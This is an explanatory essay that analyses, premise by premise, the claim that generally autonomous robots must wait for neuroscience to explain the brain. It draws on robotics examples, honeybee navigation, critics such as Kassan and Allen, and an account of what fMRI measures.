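# The argument that autonomous robots must wait for an understanding of the brain

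## What autonomy in a robot means, and what neuroscience tries to explain

An autonomous robot senses its surroundings, decides what to do and acts, without a person steering it. Some scientists and commentators think robots as broadly self-reliant as animals are many decades away. They reason that animals owe this self-reliance to their brains, and that nobody yet understands how brains produce it.

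In *Technical Opinion*, Ezenkwu and Starkey (2020) express the view behind the claim, that nature has already solved the problem of autonomy and that robots come nowhere near even the simplest animals. They recommend animals as a model for robot designers, which is milder than saying designers must wait for brain science.

Forecasts of automated physical work depend on whether the claim is true. The logistics company GXO and the robot maker Apptronik plan to bring up to 1,000 humanoid robots into warehouses over four years if trials succeed, according to Robotics & Automation News' *GXO and Apptronik plan rollout of up to 1,000 humanoid robots* (2026). Tesla has started early production of its humanoid, Optimus, on a line designed for up to a million robots a year. iXBT.com's *Tesla запустила серийное производство человекоподобных роботов Optimus в Калифорнии* (2026) lists the robot's manipulators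 among the unsolved problems, and Tesla plans to use Optimus first for dangerous, monotonous and repetitive industrial jobs. If the claim is true, these robots will be limited to such jobs for a long time. Whether it is true also affects how much AI systems could do in the physical world without people. Software that plans a building or a laboratory needs people to lay the cables and repair the pumps, unless robots can do that work unsupervised.

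### The control loop

Every robot runs a loop in which its sensors take a reading, its policy turns that reading into the next action, its motors carry out the action, and its sensors then read the changed world. The policy is a function π that gives the motor command *a* = π(*o*, *m*), where *o* is the current sensor reading and *m* is whatever memory the robot keeps.

*Principles of Robot Autonomy*, a textbook by Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues (2026), describes the loop as seeing, thinking and acting, but adds that real robots rarely run it as a single cycle. In its example of a small drone, software looks for objects in about 30 camera frames a second and updates a three-dimensional map perhaps twice a second. A planner produces a new path ten times a second, and the flight controller corrects the motors around 200 times a second to keep the drone on that path. In many robots, engineers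 write each of these parts separately. Some newer designs use a single neural network to do most of the work of turning camera images into movements, but the robot must still see, decide and act.

### Automation, teleoperation and two kinds of autonomy

In its robotics vocabulary, the International Organization for Standardization (ISO, 2021) defines autonomy as the ability to perform intended tasks based on current state and sensing, without human intervention. This is close to *task autonomy*, the ability to do one kind of task, or work in one kind of setting, without human help. *General autonomy* is the much more demanding ability to pursue varied goals for long periods in unfamiliar surroundings without human help.

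Automation is the wider term, covering any technical means of removing people from a task. Often the cheapest means is to arrange the surroundings so that nothing unexpected happens. In teleoperation, unexpected things still happen, and a person deals with them by controlling the robot in place of a policy. A draft revision of the ISO vocabulary (ISO, 2025) describes teleoperation as real-time control of a robot's motion by a human at a remote site.

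Writers disagree about where autonomy begins. A thermostat senses the temperature and switches the heating without help, so on a literal reading it meets ISO's definition of autonomy, although it is not a robot. Sifakis (2018), in *Autonomous Systems*, does not consider it autonomous, because it follows a fixed rule for a fixed goal and its input needs no interpretation. He defines autonomy as reaching a set of goals by one's own means while adapting to changes in the environment, and divides it into five functions: interpreting stimuli, keeping a model of the surroundings, choosing among goals, planning, and adjusting one's own behaviour. Ezenkwu and Starkey go further and count self-motivation and the discovery of one's own goals among the advanced attributes of autonomy. General autonomy requires neither, so a robot that took orders from its owner each morning and managed everything else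 by itself would have it.

All these abilities come in degrees. *Autonomy at Levels for Spacecraft* (2025) treats autonomy as a sliding scale that starts with purely automating repetitive tasks, and one of the scales for software agents in *Defining AI Agents* (2026) starts with a system that can carry out a single automated task. But a single scale hides the fact that a machine can run alone for months and still do only one thing.

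### Five cases

A welding arm in a car factory is an example of automation. Feedback corrects the arm as it moves, so nobody prescribes every motor command in advance. But engineers design the workplace together with the robot, as Gammelli and colleagues point out. The engineers also decide beforehand how the robot will respond to variation. Their plans don't cover a damaged car parked at an angle in an unfamiliar garage.

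*Autonomy at Levels for Spacecraft* locates a robot vacuum cleaner's autonomy in the decisions about when and where to vacuum, which the owner used to make. Ordinary vacuum cleaners already did the vacuuming itself. The robot has task autonomy for this one task, and it can handle floor plans that its designers never saw.

The driverless taxi is harder to classify. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) says that remote staff answer questions from the car and offer advice it may reject, but do not drive. In February 2026, about 70 of them were on duty at any time for a fleet of 3,000 cars, which gave over 400,000 rides a week. That is about 11,760 hours of staff time a week, or one hour for every 34 rides. One person could not remotely drive 34 rides in an hour, so the figures support Waymo's statement that the cars drive themselves. But the staff would still have time to answer a one-minute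 question on every ride.

*Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report from the office of Senator Edward J. Markey, found that all seven companies the senator approached, including Waymo, refused to disclose how often their cars ask remote staff for help. It also cites a federal investigation which found that a Waymo car passed a stopped school bus after relying on wrong information from a remote worker. Tesla told the senator that its remote staff can take over and drive a car at up to 10 miles an hour, which is teleoperation. A Waymo taxi is best described as having task autonomy, with occasional human help of unknown frequency.

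NEO, a humanoid robot for the home, moves between autonomy and remote control during a single day. 1X's product page, *NEO*, presents it as autonomous by default and offers a remote "Expert" for any chore it does not know. SlashGear's *Yes, The Neo Robot Is Real* recounts that when The Wall Street Journal spent a day with the robot in October 2025, it completed no task on its own, and a person in a virtual-reality headset controlled everything. Even with a person in control, it took over a minute to fetch a bottle of water from the fridge and almost fell while closing a dishwasher, according to smartmania.cz's *Žehlení, zalévání i úklid*. The test is a year old, and 1X says the robot learns from each remote session. Whether NEO is autonomous depends on the time and the task, because either its own policy or a person can control the same body.

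A foraging honeybee has general autonomy, within limits. It collects nectar, pollen, water and propolis, a resin used in the hive. It forages for only about two weeks, and according to *Olfactory coding in honeybees* it cannot know beforehand which scents it will meet, so it has to learn which flowers provide food. Before a young bee starts foraging, it spends two days making orientation flights to learn the area around the hive. According to *A Novel Thermal-Visual Place Learning Paradigm for Honeybees (Apis mellifera)*, if experimenters then move it in the middle of a trip, it still flies home by the most direct route, often along short cuts it has never flown. Many bees moved before they finish their orientation flights never return. Bees lack the dexterity, or skill in handling varied objects, to empty a dishwasher, but dexterity is separate from general autonomy. The bee does all this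 with a brain of just over one cubic millimetre and fewer than a million neurons, by the figures in *Are Transformers Truly Foundational for Robotics?* (2024).

### Neurons, and how researchers study them

Neuroscience tries to explain how nervous tissue does for an animal what the policy does for a robot. A neuron is a cell that signals with brief electrical pulses called spikes. When input from other neurons pushes its voltage past a threshold, it sends a spike down a thin fibre called the axon. The axon ends at synapses, junctions where the spike usually releases a chemical that makes the next cell more likely or less likely to fire. Synapses strengthen and weaken with experience, and most neuroscientists think memory depends largely on these changes. A circuit is a group of neurons whose connections let it do a particular job, such as holding a compass heading.

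Some animal behaviour does not need neurons. Ezenkwu and Starkey mention trichoplax, a small disc-shaped sea animal that feeds in a coordinated sequence without a nervous system. But nobody has found an animal without a nervous system that forages like a bee.

The main methods differ enormously in scale. Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), the best known, infers brain activity from changes in blood oxygenation.

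| Method | What researchers get | Finest detail in space | Detail in time |
|---|---|---|---|
| fMRI | Blood-oxygen changes across a whole living brain | Blocks a few millimetres wide, each with hundreds of thousands of neurons | Seconds |
| Optical imaging, mostly in animals | Light from cells that carry a fluorescent marker of activity | Single neurons, often thousands at once | Fractions of a second |
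| Electrode recording | Voltages in or near neurons | Single neurons, from one to thousands | Under a millisecond |
| Lesions | Changes in behaviour after injury or deliberate damage | A brain region; in some animals a single type of cell | None during the behaviour itself |
| Connectome | A map of neurons and their synapses, usually from electron microscopy of dead tissue | Single synapses | None: the map is a snapshot |
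| Computer model | Simulated activity to compare with the animal's | Whatever the modeller puts in | Whatever the modeller puts in |

Long-distance navigation is the behaviour that best displays general autonomy, but the brain activity behind it is among the hardest to record. *A Flying Platform to Investigate Neuronal Correlates of Navigation* describes two usual ways of working with insects. The animal either moves freely in a small arena, where wire electrodes or imaging can reach its brain, or is tethered and moves on the spot in a virtual world. Neither method can be used on a bee several kilometres from its hive.

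### What it means to understand a brain

In his book *Vision* (1982), the British neuroscientist David Marr proposed that an information-processing system can be explained at three levels: the problem it solves, the procedure it follows, and the physical parts that carry out the procedure. For a bee that has flown 300 metres east and then 400 metres north, the problem is to find the straight line home. One procedure is to add up the legs of the journey along the way and reverse the total, which here gives 500 metres roughly south-west. Biologists call this path integration. The physical parts are the neurons that hold the running total. A wheeled robot can solve the same problem by the same procedure, using wheel sensors and a processor instead of neurons.

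There are also different levels of understanding, and someone who says "nobody understands the brain" could be denying any of them. The most basic level is being able to predict behavior. Someone who has watched enough bees can predict that an experienced forager will find its way back after being moved and that a novice may well not, without knowing anything about what happens in their brains.

Explaining the mechanism behind a behaviour means saying which parts do what and how the behaviour results. Schreiber, Wunderlich and colleagues (2024) report in *Emulating insect brains for neuromorphic navigation* that imaging studies have traced the bee's straight flight home to a path-integration mechanism in its brain.

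A further step is knowing enough to build something that does the same. Schreiber and colleagues did this for homing by running an emulated insect brain, a virtual body and its environment on a single microchip. An earlier experiment on the same type of chip, in *Versatile emulation of spiking neural networks on an accelerated neuromorphic substrate* (2019), needed only 18 artificial neurons to perform about as well as a published model with 90. Four signals served as the insect's compass, and two motor neurons steered it by pushing on the left or the right, like the tracks of a tank. The insect wandered at random for 50 milliseconds, then turned for home and circled there. The chip runs about a thousand times faster than biology, so those 50 milliseconds represent about 50 seconds of flight.

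Homing of this kind is one part of what a bee does. Real foragers may also steer by remembered views and landmarks. According to *A Flying Platform to Investigate Neuronal Correlates of Navigation*, it is unknown whether and how bees combine these strategies. Menzel (2023), in *Navigation and dance communication in honeybees*, proposes that remembered pictures of the landscape, each tied to a compass direction, form a network of known places. He presents this as an intuitive model, supported by radar tracking and by the dances with which bees direct one another to food, and it does not specify neural circuits that anyone could copy.

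Being able to explain how something works does not guarantee being able to build it, or the reverse. Physicists can explain how the Sun fuses hydrogen, but nobody has yet built a power station that runs on fusion. Engineers can build and train a large neural network that works, but they often cannot say how it arrives at its output.

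## The argument, premise by premise, and who has made it

The argument that robots must wait for brain science treats general autonomy as something nobody can build before they can explain it. It has four premises:

1. The *existence premise*: animals are the only proven case of general autonomy, and they owe it to mechanisms in their brains.
2. The *ignorance premise*: nobody understands those mechanisms.
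3. The *necessity premise*: nobody can build a robot with general autonomy until somebody does understand them.
4. The *pace premise*: that understanding will take many decades.

The conclusion is that robots with general autonomy are many decades away.

Let *U* be the year in which scientists come to understand the mechanisms, and *R* the year in which engineers first build a robot with general autonomy. The necessity premise is that *R* ≥ *U*. The pace premise is that *U* is many decades ahead. These two premises alone imply that *R* is also many decades ahead. The pace premise already implies the ignorance premise, because if scientists understood the mechanisms now, *U* would not be in the future. The existence premise gives people a reason to believe the necessity premise, because a builder would naturally study the only things that have ever had general autonomy. But it does not prove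 the necessity premise, just as the fact that every flyer had wings before the first balloons carried people did not prove that flight requires wings.

Without the necessity premise, nothing connects *U* with *R*. Engineers could build the robot in ten years even if neuroscientists needed another two centuries to understand the brain. The conclusion might still be true, because robots might be hard to build for other reasons, but ignorance of the brain would no longer establish it.

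"Understand" also has to mean the same thing throughout. The ignorance premise is most plausible if understanding means a full account of how a whole brain produces behaviour, but the necessity premise is most plausible if it means knowing a few general principles, such as how an animal learns from its mistakes. If the meaning changes between the premises, both may be true, but the conclusion doesn't follow from them.

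### The strong version and the moderate one

The strong version of the argument includes the unqualified necessity premise that robots cannot be autonomous until we understand the brain. Many people who seem to hold it believe something more moderate. They may think brain science is the best route to autonomous robots, though not the only one. Or they may treat ignorance of the brain as evidence of difficulty, reasoning that autonomy is probably complicated if thousands of scientists with working examples to study cannot explain it.

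Neither moderate claim includes a date, and an engineer can test both with evidence from robotics, without knowing any neuroscience. If brain science is the best route to autonomy, designs that borrow from brains should do better than designs that don't. If autonomy is as difficult as the state of neuroscience suggests, robots should keep failing in unfamiliar places. The strong version, by contrast, rules out success in advance.

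### Animals as the proof that it can be done

Michael Häusser, a neuroscientist at University College London, used football to illustrate the existence premise in a talk at Davos in 2016. The World Economic Forum's *If robots are so smart, how come they can’t play football?* reports that he showed a Lionel Messi goal next to footage of robots falling over at the robot football world cup. He said brains are still better than computers at many tasks, particularly those involving the real world. He expects research on neurons to produce better robots, which is the moderate version of the argument. The footage shows that the robots play badly, but not that their brains are the reason, since a robot with motors too slow to catch its fall would fall even with a better brain.

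Ezenkwu and Starkey use the moth to show what robots lack. Bats hunt moths by echolocation, and over tens of millions of years moths have evolved ears that detect bats, ultrasound that jams their sonar and manoeuvres that dodge attacks. Ezenkwu and Starkey want robots to develop new skills in the same way, without anyone changing the underlying algorithm. But jamming evolved over many generations, so the example provides little evidence of what a single moth's brain can work out for itself.

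They make a more telling point when they note that some artificial networks have nearly as many connections per neuron as a cat, while moths have fewer than those networks and are far more autonomous. They conclude that designers should study the general attributes of autonomous behaviour as well as the anatomy of brains. Someone could follow that advice by watching animals closely, even if nobody ever worked out how neurons produce the behaviour.

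### What scientists do not know

The science writer John Horgan stated the ignorance premise bluntly in *Artificial brains are imminent...not!*, a Scientific American blog post from about 2010 that attacked two brain simulations. Dharmendra Modha of IBM had simulated about as many neurons as a cat's brain contains, in roughly the same arrangement. Henry Markram, who led the Blue Brain Project in Lausanne, had simulated neurons in much more detail and claimed he could build a human brain in ten years. Neither simulation could sense or move, and their activity resembled that of a brain asleep or having a seizure.

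Horgan's explanation was that neuroscientists don't know what to include in a simulation and what to leave out. Most simulations treat the neuron as the basic unit and the spike as the basic piece of information, but the brain may also process information at levels above and below these. Scientists also don't know the neural code, which Discover's *The Myth of Mind Control* describes as the rules that turn electrochemical pulses into perceptions, memories, emotions and decisions. Häusser compares studying neurons without it to reading a Morse message without knowing Morse code. Horgan suspects that brains use many codes, which may keep changing with experience.

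Markram's ten years ended in 2019 without an artificial human brain, so Horgan was right about that forecast. Horgan's statement that scientists have "no idea" how the brain encodes information is too sweeping, because researchers have traced the honeybee's flight home to a mechanism in its brain. He was also writing about copies of brains, and someone who builds a machine on other principles doesn't have to decide which parts of a neuron to simulate.

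In *A.I. Gone Awry* (Skeptic, 2006), the computer scientist Peter Kassan covers neuroscience and robotics together. He writes that neuroscience has no unifying theory and repeats another observer's joke that it makes "antiprogress", because the more information scientists collect, the less they seem to know. In thirty years their estimate of the number of neurons in the brain had risen from between three and ten billion to 100 billion, and they had learned that glial cells, which they had taken for mere scaffolding, do other work. But both corrections added to what scientists know, even if the brain now looks harder to explain.

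A more recent article, Scientific American's *Building Intelligent Machines Helps Us Learn How Our Brain Works*, says that no one is sure how the regions of the brain work together to create a coherent self, let alone how a machine could mimic that. But general autonomy doesn't require a coherent self, only that a robot's parts work together well enough to keep it going.

### From not understanding to not building

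Jaron Lanier, a computer scientist and author, gave the argument in one sentence to the New York Times columnist Maureen Dowd, who quotes it in *Silicon Valley Sharknado* (2014): "We don't yet understand how brains work, so we can't build one." The sentence is about building a brain. Just before it, Dowd reports Lanier's remark that nobody has worked out how to make a robot that can think for itself, so a reader will naturally apply the sentence to robots too, which assumes that such a robot must contain something like a brain. Love, in *Why We Can't Yet Build True Artificial Intelligence, Explained In One Sentence*, makes that assumption without comment and treats Lanier's sentence as the full explanation.

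Lanier's main complaint in the column was about credit and pay. He said translation software takes matching phrases from the work of human translators, and technology companies fail to pay those translators. Dowd adds that similar data on doctors could in theory produce a simulated doctor. These examples count against the necessity premise because the machines acquire human skills from records of what people did, although nobody understands those people's brains. An engineer could try the same approach with recordings of people folding laundry.

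Paul Allen, who co-founded Microsoft, and his colleague Mark Greaves asserted the necessity premise outright in "The Singularity Isn't Near", an October 2011 article for MIT Technology Review. They were arguing against the inventor Ray Kurzweil, who predicts that computers will overtake human brains by 2045, a moment he calls the singularity. *Existential risk from AI*, a web page that collects such arguments, quotes their key claim that without a deep scientific understanding of cognition, "we can't create the software that could spark the singularity".

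Yet Allen and Greaves did consider other ways to get the software. AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn't Near* (2015) reconstructs their article as weighing three options: understanding the brain in detail, duplicating it, and creating something equivalent from scratch. They rejected duplication because even a good scan does not show how the scanned parts behave, and building from scratch because AI research seemed far from managing it and was not improving exponentially. On this reading, their premise that understanding the brain is necessary is a judgement about how the alternatives looked in 2011, and later results can overturn it.

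Kassan also argues by elimination. He writes that without a detailed model of the chemistry of synapses there is "no hope" of modelling the brain, but this makes understanding necessary only for people who want to copy one. He rejects the alternatives on other grounds. Programs that manipulate symbols fail, he argues, because ordinary language is ambiguous. His example is CYC, a project begun in 1984 to type common sense into a computer, whose head promised human-level breadth and depth of knowledge by 2001. He says robots had stagnated for half a century, and that unlimited computing power would not help because "there aren't any programs" to run on it.

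Ezenkwu and Starkey add objections to machine learning. AlexNet, a network that learned to sort images into 1,000 categories, needed 1.2 million examples labelled by people, and a robot in a new place has nobody to label what it encounters. Reinforcement learning, which trains a policy by trial and error to increase a numerical reward, needs a person to design the reward, and a reward designed for one environment may not suit the next. But they conclude only that these methods will not achieve a high degree of autonomy on their own, and they recommend combining methods, including some that copy the way infants develop.

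An argument by elimination fails if the list of alternatives is incomplete or if one of them starts to work. Kassan could not have listed networks trained on a large part of the internet, because none existed yet. In Quanta Magazine's *AI Is Nothing Like a Brain, and That's OK* (2025), the neuroscientist Thomas Naselaris says that people working on AI are "discovering new routes to intelligence" rather than re-creating human biology. The article adds that strategies borrowed from biology could still make artificial networks more efficient and effective, which is compatible with the moderate version.

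Cannon (2011), in *The Singularity Doesn't Need Paul Allen to Understand*, attacked the necessity premise. He pointed out that scanning lets people model and simulate systems they do not understand, so they might simulate a brain before they can explain it. Allen and Greaves's point about scans is a good reply, because a simulation still needs rules for how each part behaves. Their point does not address the other alternative, in which engineers use training to find a policy, without scanning anything.

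Jeff Hawkins, the inventor of the PalmPilot, accepts a form of the necessity premise but is an optimist. Kassan's essay opens with the company Hawkins helped to found in 2005 to build intelligent machines from neuroscience. In Fast Company Middle East's *For truly intelligent AI, we need to mimic the brain’s sensorimotor principles*, Hawkins argues that the brain is the only thing everyone agrees is intelligent, and that deep learning, the training of large artificial neural networks, cannot produce true intelligence. A brain learns by moving its sensors. It predicts what it will sense after each movement, and corrects its model of the world when the prediction is wrong. He writes that engineers must use these principles but need not copy brains exactly. He thinks scientists already understand the principles well enough to start, and his own team has started. So he denies the ignorance premise,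 at least for the principles he considers necessary, and has no reason to expect a delay of many decades.

His case against deep learning is weaker than his description of the brain. His main example is ChatGPT, which he treats as a system that takes in and produces language. Engineers can also train deep networks on camera images and motor commands, so the lack of senses and movement is a limitation of some systems, not of deep learning itself.

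### The complexity brake

Allen and Greaves based the pace premise on what they called the complexity brake. As scientists study a natural system more deeply, they need more specialised knowledge and more complicated theories to describe it, so each advance makes the remaining work look larger. The Dish's *The Pace Of Progress* (2011) quotes them as saying that closer study of the brain keeps revealing more variation between neurons. They also argued that breakthroughs in understanding the brain come at irregular intervals, even though computer chips may improve on a schedule.

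Kurzweil replied within days in *Kurzweil responds* (2011), complaining that Allen had apparently not read the book whose title he was playing on. He answered the complexity brake with an argument from the genome that he had been making for years. SkepticBlog's *Kurzweil vs Myer on Brain Complexity* (2010) quotes one version, in which the human genome comes to about 800 million bytes, or about 50 million once a computer compresses its many repetitions. In Edge's *One Half an Argument*, an earlier reply to Lanier, Kurzweil put the useful part at 23 million bytes, less than Microsoft Word.

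The brain has about 100 trillion connections, and Kurzweil estimated that a list of them would take a million times more information than the genome holds. The genome must therefore specify processes that begin partly at random and then organise themselves. If that is right, scientists have to discover a limited set of growth and learning processes, which produce much of the variety that impressed Allen and Greaves.

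SkepticBlog objects that a brain also develops through interaction with its environment, so the genome does not contain everything that makes it work. A short description can also take a very long time to decipher. Biologists have had the human genome sequence for two decades, and Kurzweil agrees that nobody can reverse-engineer the brain from it. His argument sets an upper limit on how much design there is to find, but gives no estimate of how long the search will take.

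The complexity brake is not quantified either. AI Impacts objects that even if progress is slow and there is far to go, scientists will not necessarily miss a particular date. Showing that they will would require comparable measures of how far brain science has come and how fast it is moving, which Allen and Greaves did not provide.

They were also writing about software to match and surpass the human mind. Even if the necessity premise is true, a robot builder might need to understand only a brain as small as a honeybee's, in which case the complexity of the human cortex would not determine how long the builder must wait.

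### Who asserts which premise

| | Existence | Ignorance | Necessity | Pace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kassan | Unstated | Yes | Only for copying a brain | No date; the goal recedes "like the mirage it is" |
| Allen and Greaves | Unstated | Yes | Yes, for software that matches human minds | Yes: not by 2045 |
| Horgan | Unstated | Yes | Only for simulating a brain | No date; "someday" |
| Häusser | Yes | Yes | No: brain science would help | Unstated; he is hopeful |
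| Lanier | Unstated | Yes | Yes for a brain; implied for robots | Unstated |
| Ezenkwu and Starkey | Yes, with an exception for an animal that has no neurons | Unstated | No: animals are a good model | Unstated |
| Hawkins | Yes, for intelligence | No, for the main principles | Yes, for the main principles | No |

None of these writers asserts all four premises about robots. Allen and Greaves come closest, but they write about human-level software. Most of the evidence these writers offer supports the ignorance premise. The conclusion depends most on the necessity premise, but they offer little support for it beyond the claim that other approaches have failed.

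### Kassan's claims, twenty years later

Kassan's essay is the easiest to check because he gave figures and examples. He wrote that a typical artificial network in 2006 had no more than 64 input neurons, about as many hidden ones, and usually a hundred or so connections. He mistakenly put the maximum for three layers of 64 neurons at about 17 million connections. Fully connecting the layers takes 2 × 64² = 8,192 connections, and linking every output neuron to every other adds 4,032, for a total of about 12,000. His figure matches 64⁴, or 16.8 million.

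He apparently used his supposed maximum of 17 million to calculate that the human cortex is at least 600 billion times more complicated than any artificial network. He counted 10¹⁵ synapses and at least 10,000 numbers to describe each one, which makes 10¹⁹ numbers, and divided that by 17 million. GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI released in 2020, has 175 billion adjustable weights, ten thousand times his maximum, so his picture of tiny networks is obsolete. If a synapse really takes 10,000 numbers to describe, the cortex is still about 57 million times more complicated than GPT-3 by his measure, but that gap has mattered less than he expected.

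His argument about software was wrong. He reasoned that at one line of code per synapse, simulating a cortex would take a program 25 million times longer than Microsoft Windows, and that no project of that size could succeed. He conceded that the program might be simple and all the complexity might be in the data, but called the distinction unimportant. It was crucial, because engineers write a comparatively short program that trains a network, and the training sets the billions of weights.

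Kassan called language "thus far an insurmountable barrier for A.I." when explaining why Cog, a humanoid robot at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, would never behave like a two-year-old. That was a fair description in 2006, but it is no longer a reason to expect permanent failure, since language models now hold long conversations and write working software.

Kassan supported this premise with a pair of sentences from the computer scientist Terry Winograd. In one, a committee denies a group a parade permit because "they" advocated violence; in the other, because "they" feared violence. A reader knows at once that "they" means the group in the first sentence and the committee in the second, but the grammar doesn't show this. Kassan argued that a program would need extensive, perhaps unlimited, knowledge of the world to tell the difference. In 2011 Hector Levesque proposed a test made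 of such pairs, the Winograd Schema Challenge. Kocijan, Davis and colleagues (2024) report in *The defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* that several AI systems scored above 90 per cent by 2019. Developers had first trained these language models on large amounts of text and then adjusted them on similar problems. Kassan may have been right that a program needs knowledge of committees and marches, but nobody had to enter that knowledge by hand.

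Allen used a similar example, the inference that a tightrope walker must have excellent balance. In a forum thread about his article, *Why the singularity is hard and won't be happening on schedule*, one commenter guessed that by the time AI could make this inference, human-level AI would probably be close. Language models now make it easily but still cannot run a household. The Winograd paper, co-written by the prominent deep-learning critics Gary Marcus and Ernest Davis, among others, also discusses how much such substitute tasks reveal about a system's intelligence.

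These results count against the necessity premise as a general principle, because engineers built systems that resolve pronouns and converse before anyone could explain how the brain does either. The results don't show that the same will happen with physical autonomy, because robot developers cannot download a record of every push and grip the way language model developers can download text.

Kassan's other claims have held up better. He noted that scientists had mapped the roughly 300 neurons of the worm *C. elegans* but that no one had a computer model of them. Researchers have since built partial models, but he is still right that mapping neurons is different from modeling them. He also doubted that robots had reached the level of insects, and Ezenkwu and Starkey agreed fourteen years later. His figure of 10,000 neurons for an insect brain, though, is far too low for a honeybee, which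 has nearly a million.

He was partly right about testing too. Even a grid of 8 × 8 black or white squares has 2⁶⁴ possible patterns, about 18 quintillion, so nobody can check a network's response to all of them. He also said that nobody can "fix" a faulty network. That is too strong, because engineers can train it further, but they often cannot trace a fault to its cause or be sure that the new training has removed it for every input. This is a serious problem for a robot meant to work in unfamiliar surroundings, and knowing how a bee's brain works would not obviously solve it.

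### Claims that more neuroscience would not answer

Some critics argue that computers cannot understand anything, or cannot be conscious, however much we learn about the brain. Bishop (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence is stupid and causal reasoning wont fix it*, argues that even a sufficiently accurate simulation of the brain on a digital computer would not have a mind, because a machine that only computes "cannot understand anything at all".

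Bishop draws on the philosopher John Searle's Chinese Room. Searle imagined a person who knows no Chinese, sitting in a room with a rulebook for matching Chinese symbols to other Chinese symbols. The answers might convince a Chinese speaker, although the person inside understands none of them. Searle argued that a computer is in the same position. If he is right, no rulebook would give a computer understanding, even one copied from a brain, so Bishop's objection would stand even if neuroscientists fully understood the brain. Lanier and Horgan, by contrast, point to a gap in knowledge that research could close.

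General autonomy is also defined by what a robot does. A robot that looked after itself and its tasks for a year in a strange town would have general autonomy whether or not it understood anything in Searle's sense. Bishop accepts that machines without understanding can drive cars and beat the best players at Go, but he says there has been almost no progress in getting machines to apply knowledge from one domain seamlessly in another. That is a claim about performance, so researchers can test it with robots. If a robot carries its skills over to new kinds of work, either it understands or the work did not require understanding.

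Kirkpatrick (2025) makes both kinds of claim. He argues that mathematicians prove theorems that lie outside the logic of artificial computers, and that neurons do more complex things than transistors. The first claim is about the limits of computation, and no discovery about neurons would settle it. Neuroscientists can investigate the second, but the complexity of neurons would delay robots only if robots needed something equally complex in place of neurons.

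## What brain imaging measures and what can be inferred from it

Many people know neuroscience mainly through pictures of a brain with a few coloured patches, and most of those pictures come from fMRI. Critics who say nobody understands the brain often point to how little these pictures explain. If the pictures do explain little, that supports the ignorance premise only to the extent that scientists depend on fMRI to find out how brains produce behaviour.

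### From neurons to a coloured map

Neurons spend much of their energy undoing the effects of signalling. When a synapse releases its chemical, charged atoms flow through the membrane of the next cell, and molecular pumps then push them back. The pumps run on energy that the cell gets from glucose and oxygen, which the blood supplies.

Active neurons also widen small arteries nearby, which brings in more blood. According to *High-temporal resolution functional PET/MRI reveals coupling between human metabolic and hemodynamic brain response*, researchers have come to treat the rise in blood flow and the rise in energy use as parallel effects of neural activity, rather than assuming that energy use causes an oxygen shortage, which then increases blood flow.

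The extra blood delivers more oxygen than the neurons use. Haemoglobin, the protein that carries oxygen in the blood, slightly distorts the scanner's magnetic field once it has given up its oxygen, which weakens the signal the scanner measures. Fresh blood dilutes the oxygen-poor haemoglobin, and the resulting increase in signal is called the BOLD signal.

Epp, Castrillón and colleagues (2025), in *BOLD signal changes can oppose oxygen metabolism across the human cortex*, measured these steps while people did mental arithmetic. In the areas where the BOLD signal rose, blood flow increased by 6.5 per cent and oxygen use by 3.1 per cent, but the signal itself rose by only 0.37 per cent. The link between flow and oxygen use is Fick's principle:

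oxygen use = blood flow × oxygen content of arterial blood × fraction of that oxygen extracted

If blood flow rises by 6.5 per cent and oxygen use by 3.1 per cent, the fraction of oxygen extracted from the blood is multiplied by 1.031 ÷ 1.065, or about 0.97. The brain's grey matter normally extracts about 39 per cent of the oxygen that reaches it, so the fraction falls to about 38 per cent, and a difference of this size produces the bright patch on the map.

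*fMRI Beyond the Clinic* describes a typical experiment, in which a person lies still in the scanner for thirty seconds, performs a task for thirty seconds and then lies still again. Software divides the brain into about 150,000 small blocks called voxels and compares each voxel's signal during the task with its signal at rest. Researchers choose a statistical threshold and colour the voxels that exceed it. With so many comparisons, some voxels will exceed it by chance unless the researchers correct for this.

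The colour usually shows how confident researchers can be that the signal differs between the two conditions. Neurons in an uncoloured voxel may still be active, but equally so in both conditions. The comparison also depends on pure insertion, the assumption that a researcher can add one mental process to a task without changing the others. For example, subtracting a scan of people reading numbers from a scan of people adding them is meant to isolate addition, but people may read numbers differently when they know they have to add them. In *What we can do and what we cannot do with fMRI*, Logothetis (2008) argues that the assumption often fails for mental processes and is bound to fail for neurons, because their responses do not simply add up.

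### A million neurons and a five-second delay

A voxel in a standard scanner is often a cube with 3-millimetre sides. *A Brief History of Simulation Neuroscience* gives an average of 40,000 neurons and 300 million synapses per cubic millimetre of human cortex. At that density, the voxel contains about 1.1 million neurons and 8 billion synapses, although lower density estimates put the number of neurons nearer 700,000. The voxel has about twenty times the volume of a honeybee's brain, so all the neural activity a bee uses to forage, learn the landscape and fly home would contribute only part of the single number measured for the voxel.

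The BOLD signal begins to rise a second or two after neurons become active, peaks after about five seconds and takes perhaps another ten to settle. A spike lasts about one millisecond. If someone knocks your arm, reflexes begin to correct its position in less than 50 milliseconds, and if a cup slides as you reach for it, your hand starts to change course within about 150 milliseconds. By the time the signal peaks, you may have caught the cup and put it down again, and a small drone's flight controller would have corrected the motors about a thousand times.

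Researchers can allow for a known delay, but they cannot easily recover the order of events that the blood response has blurred together. fMRI also blurs activity in space, which is just as serious for anyone studying movement. In a monkey's motor cortex, neighboring neurons often fire most strongly for reaches in different directions, and a voxel combines their activity. Scientists can use fMRI to find the regions that take part in catching a cup, but not the sequence of signals that closes the hand.

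Better scanners would help answer some questions. Logothetis suggested that voxels of 0.7 × 0.7 × 1 millimetres, measured every couple of seconds, might be ideal for most basic and clinical research. At the density above, each would still contain about 20,000 neurons. He thought this resolution was fine for studying how large systems such as memory or language work together, and quoted the anatomist Valentino Braitenberg's remark that nobody should read a newspaper with a microscope. But an engineer who wanted to copy the way a brain controls a hand would need data on individual neurons.

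### Which activity the signal reflects

Logothetis's main objection would remain even with a perfect scanner. He and his colleagues used electrodes to record from neurons in the visual cortex of monkeys while scanning the animals. The BOLD signal matched slow voltage changes, which mostly reflect the input to a region and the processing inside it, somewhat better than it matched spikes. In some cases the neurons stopped spiking while the BOLD signal stayed as strong as before. A bright patch on a scan can therefore mark a region that is receiving and processing a great deal but sending almost nothing to the rest of the brain or the muscles.

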